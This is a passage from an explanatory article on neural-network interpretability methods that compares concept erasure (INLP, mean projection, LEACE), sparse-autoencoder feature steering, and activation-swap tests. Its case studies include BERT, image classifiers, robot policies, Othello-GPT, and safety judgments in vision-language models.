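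The pattern of errors is better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech than the overall drop in accuracy is. With the target words hidden, deleting coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners (words such as "the") from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. This makes sense if BERT uses part of speech, because knowing that a hidden word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say" after the deletion.

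### Removing less

INLP deleted hundreds of directions from activations of only 768 numbers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which needs no trained probe. It averages the activations in each class and deletes the direction of the difference between the averages. One such projection stopped linear classifiers from detecting gender in word vectors about as well as many rounds of INLP did. INLP did better on some measures of bias, but replacing the rounds after the eighth with random projections gave similar improvements, so the later rounds were probably not finding subtler traces of gender.

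*LEACE* proves that an edit prevents every linear probe from achieving a lower expected error than a constant guess if and only if it gives all classes the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because the average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's average activation, so every linear score then has the same average in every class.

Many edits do this, and the method that shares the paper's name (short for least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

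r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, the edit removes at most one direction.

Suppose activations with the concept average (5, 4), those without it average (1, 4), both kinds are equally common, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. LEACE sets the first coordinate to its overall average, 3. An activation of (5, 4) becomes (3, 4), and an output that sums the coordinates falls from 9 to 7. The earlier projection with w = (1, 0) would give (0, 4) and an output of 4. Both edits remove the concept, but the projection also removes the average value of 3 that the downstream network normally receives.

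Even a perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. Suppose that after the edit, three inputs without the concept all score 0 on some linear scale, and three inputs with it score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, but two of the three inputs with the concept still score higher than all those without it. Information can also remain within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be readable among the nurses alone even when it is unreadable across a whole set of professions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each group that the task separates.

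### The 2025 replication

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. They covered only dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech, because the data for the other properties were unavailable. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for these properties, while the other methods removed 41, 45 and 12. The table shows the percentage word accuracy after each edit and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.1%.

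| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than the targeted edit for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With mean projection and LEACE, the targeted edit did more damage for all three, and random removal had almost no effect. Adding the correct labels back brought accuracy to nearly 97% for every property after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for dependency labels after INLP.

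INLP's failure is partly due to a flawed control. An activation of 768 numbers has only 768 independent directions, so removing 779 random ones deletes all of it. INLP's own directions overlap, so removing 738 of them in a version of the experiment with hidden words eliminated only 425 independent dimensions. The random control therefore removed much more than the edit it should have matched. Mean projection and LEACE largely avoid this problem because they remove few directions.

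Cleaner removal also changed the size of the effects. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the original study, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information. Removing fine-grained parts of speech now had the largest effect, lowering the score by 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because INLP removed a different amount for each, and the replication supports that decision.

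The results of the two cleaner methods still differ by a factor of two on dependency labels, and each comes from a single run. They are better evidence that BERT uses these properties than of how much it uses them.

### Deletions that should impair only some decisions

The BERT experiments mostly measured one overall score. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, designed a test that specifies in advance which decisions deleting a concept should impair and which it should leave intact. It is one of four tests they based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts must be like.

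The experiment used generated images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. A "dax", for example, differs from a "slup" only in layout and from a "blick" only in shape. Five image networks turned the images into activations, and a linear classifier on top of each network predicted the class.

If the classifier uses layout, deleting layout should make it confuse a dax with a slup but not with a blick. Lovering and Pavlick required accuracy on the deleted property to fall to chance, which is 33% for layout, and accuracy on the other properties to stay above 75%. They deleted the property with one round of INLP.

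All five networks failed, because the classifiers could still identify the deleted property far more often than chance. Further rounds of INLP lowered accuracy on every property, including those the researchers wanted to preserve. Yet the networks had largely passed a related test, in which the same kind of deletion stopped a probe from detecting the deleted property but still let it detect the others.

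One explanation is that the probe and the classifier depend on different parts of the activation. A network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately and also have a direction for "dax" as a whole, in which case the classifier could use the "dax" direction and ignore the other two. Lovering and Pavlick also accept that the deletion may have failed, which seems at least as likely. After one round of INLP, a linear classifier can often still read the same property from other directions, which is why the algorithm normally repeats. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the classifiers used layout, shape and outline. It does show that a probe's failure to read a property does not confirm that an edit removed it.

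### Four conditions for calling a property causal

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applied removal on a much larger scale. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Clinicians have long described these recordings with hand-made measures, such as signal strength in a particular frequency band. The study tested whether three large pretrained EEG models used each of 63 such measures in five clinical tasks, including sleep staging and seizure detection, for a total of 945 combinations of model, task and measure.

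For each combination, the researchers found the layer where a probe read the measure best and erased it there with a simplified version of LEACE that skips the whitening step. They called the measure "representation-causal" only if it met four conditions:

1. A probe can read the measure from the activations, and does so better than it reads shuffled or random values.
2. Erasing the measure lowers performance on test data, and the lower end of the estimated range for that drop is above zero.
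3. The drop remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 63 measures at once.
4. The drop is larger than the one from erasing a random set of directions.

Of the 945 combinations, 648 (68.6%) met all four conditions, 199 (21.1%) were readable but did not pass the removal test, and 98 (10.4%) were not readable. So nearly a quarter of the readable cases lacked sufficient evidence of use.

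The figure of 648 is probably higher than the number of measures the models use individually. Any excess over the random control, however small, satisfies the fourth condition, and the control does not always remove the same number of directions as the edit. Many of the measures are also closely correlated, so erasing one can damage others. Only six measures counted as causal for one model in a stress-detection task, but all 63 did for another model in seizure detection. It is hard to believe that a model relies on all 63 separately.

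As a further check, the study gave a simple classifier only the causal measures. It recovered on average 79.3% of the large models' advantage over a classifier given random numbers, so the measures contain much of the information the tasks require. But a classifier given all 63 measures did about as well in most cases, so this result is weak evidence that the four conditions picked out the right measures.

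## The view that adjusting one learned feature shows what it does

The EEG study could test only the 63 measures clinicians had already defined, and the BERT experiments only properties linguists had labelled. Researchers who adjust learned features don't need a list of concepts in advance, because a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. When a person names a feature, the name implies a prediction. If a feature stands for blue feathers and a bird classifier uses it, turning the feature down should change the classifier's answer from "blue jay" to a similar species that isn't blue.

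A researcher can also turn the feature up, or turn it down only partway. Removing the feature gives only one comparison, and general damage to the network can produce the same result. Damage usually lowers performance whether the researcher raises or lowers the activation, so it is a poor explanation if the score for "blue jay" falls when the feature goes down and rises when it goes up. The intermediate settings show how strongly the score depends on the feature.

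The best-known early demonstration came from Anthropic in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial language models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. They required that a feature's named concept be reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature produce behaviour that fits the name. When they fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic reported in a public announcement that week, *Golden Gate Claude*, that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge when the feature was turned up.

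This shows that the feature can drive the model's behaviour, but it shows much less about what the feature does in ordinary answers, because ordinary text never raises it to ten times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### The six-step edit

Stevens and colleagues edit an image model in six steps. They reconstruct the activation with the SAE, compute the reconstruction error, change one or more feature values, decode the result, add the error back, and compare the network's outputs with and without the edit. Adding the error back keeps the SAE's inaccuracies out of the comparison, which can matter even when they look tiny. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, studied OpenVLA, a network that controls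 a robot arm. At layer 31, their SAE captured 99.5% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with the reconstructions, without any edit, reduced the robot's success rate in simulation from 68.0% to 34.8%. At three earlier layers, the success rate fell to almost zero. A second policy, π0.5, performed almost as well after the same replacement, so the effect has to be tested on each network.

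With the error added back, h changes only by what the researcher did to the feature values. If the researcher multiplies the value of a single feature, with present value z and direction d, by α, that feature's contribution goes from zd to αzd, so

h′ = h + αzd − zd = h + (α − 1)zd

An α of 0 switches the feature off, 1 leaves the activation as it was, and 2 doubles the feature. Take h = (3, 4), z = 2 and d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the last layer computes a score with the weights (1, −0.5). The ordinary score is 3 − 2 = 1. With α = 0,

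h′ = (3, 4) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)

and the score falls to 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. With α = 2 it rises to 1.4. In this example the score changes by the same amount for each step in α, because only one linear layer follows the edit. A deeper network can respond to small changes and ignore large ones, or the reverse.

If z is zero, the edit does nothing for any value of α, so scaling cannot test what would happen if an absent feature appeared. To test that, a researcher has to set the feature to a chosen value, as Anthropic did with the bridge feature.

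Switching a feature off also doesn't erase its direction from the activation. In the example, h is 5 times d. The projection methods from the previous section would remove all of it, leaving (0, 0) and a score of 0. The SAE edit removes only the 2 units that the SAE attributes to this feature. The other 3 units come from the SAE's baseline, its other features or the error that the fifth step puts back. If the SAE has captured only part of a concept, the rest of the network can still use the part that remains.

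### Blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP to distinguish 200 bird species, with 79.9% accuracy. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found the "blue feathers" feature among the most active ones there. When they turned that feature down, the classifier's prediction changed from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue plumage.

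They give three more cases. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the classification of a tropical kingbird, which has a yellow chest, to gray kingbird. Suppressing one for a black necklace of markings changed a Canada warbler's classification to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. Suppressing one for red feathers changed a purple finch's to field sparrow. These changes are better evidence than an ordinary error would be. A classifier that was merely damaged could have output any of the other 199 species, but each time the new output was a species that resembles the original bird and lacks the suppressed trait.

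The second experiment used DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without captions. The researchers added a linear layer that gives every patch of a photograph one of 151 labels, such as "sand" or "water". They then suppressed a sand feature in all patches of a beach scene. The labels on the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels stayed essentially the same.

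Stevens and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are functionally independent of one another. Part of the result has a less interesting explanation. If the sand feature is inactive on a patch of sky, z is already zero there, so switching the feature off leaves the patch untouched. The sky could change only because DINOv2's final layer, which follows the edit, mixes information between patches. Patches where several features are active are a harder test, and the results there are less tidy. When the researchers suppressed a "bed" feature, the label for the pillows changed to "pillow", which is reasonable, but the label for the bedspread changed to "table". Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van, so the feature covers more than cars.

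All of this evidence is qualitative. Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand in an interactive tool and present individual photographs. They don't count how often such edits change the answer as predicted, or compare them with edits to random features. The results are also as much about the linear layers as about the image models. The layer trained to name birds relies on "blue feathers", but CLIP may not rely on that feature when matching a picture with a caption.

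### Editing the weights

Flovik, whose maps of hidden features appeared earlier, measured the effects of suppression over whole test sets, but by editing the network's weights. The main experiments used ResNet-18 and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes that include churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. The last layer of this network computes the score for a class by multiplying each of 512 numbers by a weight and adding the results. To suppress a feature with direction d, Flovik replaced each weight wⱼ with

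w′ⱼ = wⱼ × max(0, 1 − γ|dⱼ|)

where γ is the strength of the edit. The weights shrink most at the positions where the feature's direction is largest, and the maximum keeps them from changing sign. A plus sign in place of the minus strengthens the feature.

This makes it possible to measure how much a class depends on a feature. Flovik defines the critical strength as the smallest γ at which the class's score, leaving out its constant, falls to zero. Suppose that one number adds 6 to the score for "church" and another subtracts 2, and that d has the entries 0.8 and 0 at those two positions. The score is then

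6(1 − 0.8γ) − 2 = 4 − 4.8γ

which reaches zero at γ = 0.83. If a third number that the feature doesn't touch added another 3, the score would never fall below 1, however strong the edit. A class with other evidence to fall back on can therefore have a high critical strength or none at all.

A class can stop being the top answer while its own score is still positive, because another class may overtake it. This made little difference in ResNet-18, where the typical critical strength was close to the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. The gap was wider in a vision transformer, so the critical strength is a poorer guide there to when the answer will change.

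In the photograph that contained both a church and a golf ball, either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball". Over the whole test set, suppressing the church feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. Flovik repeated this with ten autoencoders trained from different random starting points. The autoencoders learned different sets of features, but accuracy fell in almost the same way each time, so the result does not depend on one particular set.

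Features shared by several classes had more complicated effects. Churches and some old, column-shaped petrol pumps both activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which Flovik attributes to the many other signs of a church, such as stained glass. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, while strengthening it slightly lowered that accuracy. Flovik concludes that the network treats towers as evidence against chain saws. However, the network may have been mistaking a few chain saws for petrol pumps, in which case lowering the petrol pump score would correct those errors even if towers had no influence on the chain saw score.

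On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the autoencoder separated the classes less well. One feature responded strongly to babies and also to boys and girls. Suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish still lowered accuracy on that class, but strong edits disturbed other classes more than they had on Imagenette.

A weight edit applies to every image the network processes afterwards and doesn't need the autoencoder at run time, while an activation edit lasts for one run and leaves the network unchanged. Flovik's factor at each position is the same for every class, so editing the weights gives the same scores as multiplying the activation by those factors. With h = (3, 4), d = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 1, the factors are 0.4 and 0.2, and the network behaves as if h were (1.2, 0.8). The SAE edit moves h only along d, by an amount that depends on how active the feature is. Flovik's edit shrinks everything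 stored at the affected positions, even in an image where the feature is absent, so some off-target effect is inherent. Adding a fixed amount of the same feature directions to the activations gave similar results on these tasks, so the difference was small in practice.

### A deepfake detector examined in three ways

Deepfake detectors decide whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, and a court that relies on one would want to know why it gave its answer. A heatmap often helps little, because it tends to cover most of the face. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) combined Grad-CAM with concept maps and edits on a single detector, an Xception network trained on the FaceForensics++ collection.

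Their method differs from an SAE but also works without concept labels. It learned 16 concepts, each with one direction for reading the concept from a patch and another for writing it into the activation. Alongside the heatmap, one set of maps shows where each concept appears in a face, and a second set shows how much it contributes to the score in each place. The edits then test whether adding or removing a concept changes the answer.

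The comparison revealed a concept that was present but barely used. This concept, which the researchers called "real mouth", was active in 89% of the real test images but in only 7% of those made with a method called DeepFakes, so it could help tell the two apart. Yet the detector's output was almost insensitive to it, with a score of 0.09 for the "real" class, compared with 0.99 for a concept covering the nose and mouth.

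Vanian and colleagues tested the concepts together by taking pairs of images, splitting each activation into a neutral base and a set of concept values, and giving the first image the concept values of the second. The detector's answer for the first image then matched its answer for the second in 87.34% of cases. In another test, they corrected 99.8% of the detector's errors by adding and removing concepts in the misclassified images.

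They consider this strong evidence that the concepts mainly determine the detector's output, but the numbers are less impressive than they look. With only two possible answers and 78% of the test images fake, about 66% of the pairs would have matched before any edit if they were drawn at random. The transfer also replaces all 16 values at once, so it cannot show what any one concept does. As for the corrected errors, a large enough change in a suitable direction will usually flip a two-way decision, and the study does not report how often random changes of the same size would have done so.

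The evidence for individual concepts comes from 20 images, half of them classified correctly. The researchers changed one concept at a time, for example removing "fake mouth" and "fake skin" and adding "real eyes", and on average the scores moved steadily towards the other answer. But they had chosen which concepts to edit, and which to name "real" or "fake", partly by measuring how sensitive the output was to each concept. Unlike the Clark's nutcracker example, then, the finding that "fake mouth" pushes the detector towards "fake" doesn't confirm an independent prediction. The edits could have tested whether the concept really concerns mouths, but the evidence for this is its overlap with the mouth region and an inspection of the images that activated it most.

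### Scaling features while a robot acts

The effects of an edit can build up in a robot because its movements change what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier gives one answer per image. Jin and colleagues tested single features in OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0.5 consists of a backbone, which processes images and text, and an "action expert", which produces the movements.

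To choose features, they recorded the robot arm's path in unedited runs and found the moments that define the path's shape, such as a grasp or a release. They ranked the features by how sharply their values changed at those moments. They then switched off the top features one at a time, and did the same with random features. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over the features tested.

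| Part of the network | No edit | Selected feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, adjusting the selected features clearly reduced performance and adjusting random ones did not, which is the result supporters of this view hope for. In the action expert, however, adjusting almost any highly active feature made the robot fail. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity and do not claim that these features represent particular events.

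The random features are an incomplete control, because switching off a less active feature changes the activation less. The researchers therefore matched the size of the edits in a separate test on layer 17 of the action expert. Reducing the selected feature to 60% of its value lowered success from 99% to 77%. An equally large edit along a direction picked from 64 random ones lowered it to 89%, so the size of the edit may account for almost half of the drop. A direction found by principal component analysis, a much older method, lowered success to 79.5%, nearly as much as the SAE feature did.

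The selected features were not specific to their tasks either. Jin and colleagues suppressed 30 features that scored highly for an event in one task, both in that task and in a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. Presumably many of these features serve movements that most tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

Success rates also don't measure how the robot moves, so the researchers measured how high it lifted a bowl before putting it down. They scaled six features on each of two tasks. On each task, raising one feature to 1.5 times its value made the robot lift the bowl higher, by 6.1 cm on one and 7.2 cm on the other, and every run still succeeded. Removing a feature cannot reveal this kind of graded change. However, the researchers highlight the features that worked best, and one of these two features was a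 random one they had included for comparison.

A follow-up tested another feature from 30 new starting positions. Switching this feature off made every run fail, and halving it changed the lift by no more than chance would explain. The bowl rose 0.9 cm higher than normal at 1.5 times the feature's value and only 0.6 cm higher at twice its value, so the effect was real but small and did not always increase with the feature's value. When the researchers gave the robot an unrelated instruction, amplifying the feature no longer raised the bowl. The feature seems to adjust a movement the robot is already making, and there is no evidence from these experiments that it can start one.

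Jin and colleagues also tried scaling on a physical arm that had to approach red or yellow poker-style chips on request. The more strongly they suppressed a feature at layer 17, the farther the arm ended up from the requested colour. Effects at earlier layers were noisier. They kept the edits mild because the simulated robot went from normal behaviour to failure over a narrow range of α, and an unstable physical arm can injure someone.

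### How practitioners used the edits

In these studies, the people who invented or adapted a method also tested it. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers use feature edits to find out why a version of CLIP had misclassified an image. Seven of the eight had never edited activations before. In one task, words written on the image had misled the model, and in the other, the model gave a woman a lower-status job title than it gave a man in the same scene.

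The participants first saw a list of SAE features, ranked by their estimated contribution to the answer, with example images for each. All eight reasoned from correlations, concluding that written text was probably to blame because a feature for it ranked near the top. They then received a slider that multiplies a feature's value by 1 + m, with m between −1 and 1. This is the same edit as before, with α = 1 + m.

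With the slider, all eight participants went from inspecting features to changing them to test their effects, and all eight corrected both errors. Six stated a hypothesis before they changed anything. One of them predicted that making a certain concept less important would change the answer to "CEO", and it did. The other two tried edits until something worked. One of these two corrected the first error on the fourth attempt without recognising that written text was the problem, so a successful edit does not show that the person who made it understood the cause.

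The participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. Before they had the slider, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible and fitted the picture. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their edits. One called this "a kind of verification of my hypothesis".

The study's design limits what we can conclude from this. Everyone used the ranked list first and the slider second, so practice alone may explain some of the change, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. A person could guess the causes of both errors from the image, which probably helps explain why nobody failed. Seven participants turned suspicious features down, and only two turned helpful ones up. Most participants therefore made little use of the chance to test a feature in both directions, though the tool may have encouraged this by ranking features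 by their contribution to the wrong answer.

Only one participant understood that the slider multiplies a feature's value. Several others thought it changed the model's weights. Even so, five mentioned limits to their conclusions without being asked, and one doubted whether the concepts were independent enough to change one without affecting the rest. Three would not rely on the explanations without wider checks, such as results on a full test set. Another suggestion was to add a score to the tool that shows how much each correction worsens results on all the other images.

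## The view that only swapped-in natural activations give a fair test

Advocates of swaps think it is fairer to replace a feature's value with one the network computed on another input than with one a person chose. Participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues chose each new value by moving a slider, and researchers choose the value when they set a feature to zero or to ten times its maximum. A swap also lets the researcher predict a particular new answer, because the other input shows what the inserted value should mean. Removing a feature usually lets the researcher predict only that the network will do worse.

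### A swap, step by step

Researchers edit the network's run on one input, called the base, using a value from its run on another input, called the source. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher believes that one part of the network, L3, stores the sum of the first two numbers.

1. Run the network on the base input, (1, 3, 5). It outputs 9.
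2. Run it on the source input, (4, 5, 6). It outputs 15. Record the value at L3.
3. Run the base input again, but put the recorded value in L3 and let the rest of the network finish as usual.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. If L3 stores the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9. The network should add the third number of the base input, 5, and output 14.

Other hypotheses predict other outputs. If L3 stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If it stored only the third, the output would be 10. If the network didn't use L3, the output would stay at 9.

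Setting L3 to zero could also separate these hypotheses, but only if an activation of zero stood for the number zero. The network might store the sum as twice its value minus 7, in which case an activation of zero would stand for 3.5. A swap works without knowing how the network stores the sum, because we can tell from the source input which number the copied value represents.

### Measuring the effect

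When the output is a score or a probability, researchers often report how far the swap moved it from the base result towards the source result:

recovery = (patched output − base output) ÷ (source output − base output)

Suppose a model gives a 0.2 probability that the base input is safe and a 0.9 probability that the source input is safe. If a swap raises the base result to 0.62, it closes 0.42 of the 0.7 gap, so recovery is 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the swap left the base result unchanged, and 1 means it reproduced the source result.

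Recovery can fall outside this range when different parts of an activation push the output in opposite directions. Let y = 2a − c, with (a, c) equal to (1, 1) on the base input and (3, 3) on the source. The ordinary outputs are 1 and 3. Copying only a gives 6 − 1 = 5, so recovery is (5 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 2. Copying only c gives 2 − 3 = −1, so recovery is (−1 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = −1. In the source run, c cancels part of the effect of a, but each swap copies only one of them. Recovery can also become very large if the base and source outputs are almost equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

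A recovery below 1 doesn't necessarily count against a hypothesis. In the adding network, a perfectly successful swap has a recovery of (14 − 9) ÷ (15 − 9) = 0.83. The researcher needs a hypothesis about the whole computation to know what recovery to expect.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make such hypotheses precise with the theory of causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple causal model, with a few variables and a rule for each, and matches every variable with a part of the network. The researcher then makes the same swap in both and checks whether their outputs agree. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

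accuracy = (swaps whose output the causal model predicts correctly) ÷ (all swaps tested)

One of their example tasks takes four shapes as input, in two pairs. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The causal model decides whether shapes one and two match, then whether shapes three and four match, and then compares the two results.

In the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. In the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also False. If the researcher copies the part that stores whether the second pair matches from the source run into the base run, the network should treat both pairs as matching and output True. This prediction is demanding because neither ordinary run gave that answer. The recovery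 formula can't be used to measure this result, because the base and source outputs are the same.

With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that agrees with the causal model on every such swap. A network that had memorised the 81 answers would be just as accurate on ordinary inputs, but it might have no part that stores whether the second pair matches, in which case it would fail many of the swaps.

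Accuracy can be well above zero even when the swapped part of the network has no effect. In 5 out of 9 combinations, the second pair matches in both the base and the source or in neither, so the causal model predicts no change. Swapping a part that has no effect would therefore score 56%.

The theory gives a meaning only to activation values that the network produces on some input, which is the formal reason for preferring swaps. Each of these values is assigned the value that the causal model's variable has on the same input. When Geiger and colleagues describe a removal experiment this way, the causal model contains only a switch for whether the researcher has erased the concept, and no variable for the concept's values. They conclude that removal can test whether a network uses a concept but cannot characterise how. For example, deleting part of speech from BERT lowered its accuracy but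 could not show what BERT would predict if it treated a hidden noun as a verb, whereas swapping in activations from a sentence with a hidden verb might.

Supporters of this view also argue that steering a network with a value doesn't show that the network ordinarily uses it. Suppose a network adds a number c to its output, and c is 0 on every possible input. Raising c to 5 changes the output, so a researcher can control the network through c, but c plays no part in any ordinary answer. Swapping in the value of c from another input would correctly have no effect, because that value is also 0.

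### When no single neuron will do

A swap can fail because the researcher copied the wrong numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that outputs True only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

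h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source input (1, 1). Copying the first input from the source should change the answer from False to True. But if the researcher copies h₁, the values become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, and the answer stays False. Each neuron mixes both inputs, so copying one neuron transfers some information about each.

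The solution is to rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, swap one coordinate there, and undo the rotation. For a single direction d of length one, this amounts to

h′ = h + [(source h · d) − (h · d)] d

With d = (0.94, 0.34), the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1, so h′ is (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs True. This is the same kind of addition as in steering, except that the source input determines the amount.

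Nobody knows the rotation in a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search, the method the paper introduces, finds it by gradient descent. The causal model supplies the correct outputs for many swaps, and the search adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs match the correct ones. A concept may need several coordinates, so *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tried different numbers of them and scored the result on swaps kept out of the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids this trial and error by learning a mask along with the rotation.

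Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on two tasks, but the network appeared to store the relation itself in only one of them. In a version of the matching problem, the network had a representation of "the first pair matches" that they could not break down into representations of the individual objects. The other task was to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The part of the network that seemed to store the relation between the words turned out to contain the identities of both words. Copying both words also copies any relation between them, so the swaps worked perfectly even though that part did not store the relation itself.

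Swaps can mislead in other ways. Mixing activations from two runs may create an activation that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem. More than one alignment may also fit the same network, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines that possibility.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made equally specific predictions without using swaps. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The training data contained only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction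 was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers left every game with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data. They then trained nonlinear probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

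To find out whether the model used this information, they wrote a new board state into its activations. They picked one square, such as a white disc they wanted to turn black, and changed the activation in small steps until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error for the new board with respect to x)

Here x is the activation at the latest move and α is the step size. Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer to the last, because later layers would otherwise use information about the old board. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. They found that they could control the predictions with these edits.

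This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy would have been, because the rules of the game determine what the model should predict. Advocates of swaps would still object that the edited activations came from following a probe's gradient and that no sequence of moves had produced them.

Later work on Othello mostly strengthened the evidence that the network represents the board. The linear probes in the original study had error rates above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work, but probing more models cannot show that any of them uses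 the board to choose moves.

### Where a safety verdict takes shape

Recent studies use swaps to follow a piece of information through a network. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, studied three models that take both an image and a text prompt as input. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, which decides whether the prompt and image are safe in combination. With a picture of an electrical socket, for example, "Can I plug my computer in here?" is safe, but the same question about a finger is not. Other pairs kept the prompt and changed part of the image. The models had to answer Yes for safe or No for unsafe.

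The researchers kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly. They copied the activation at one position in the prompt, one layer at a time, from the safe run into the unsafe run and vice versa. In early layers, copying the activation at the changed word gave a recovery close to 1. This effect faded in the middle layers. At about the depth where it reached zero, copying the activation at the last position of the prompt began to have an effect. The model produces its answer from that position.

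The handoff layer is the first layer where copying the last position's activations from the safe run gives an average recovery above 0.5. The table gives this layer for both kinds of pairs, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Layers | Text pairs tested | Handoff, text | Image pairs tested | Handoff, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 36 | 45 | 25 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 32 | 19 | 15 | 18 |
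| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |

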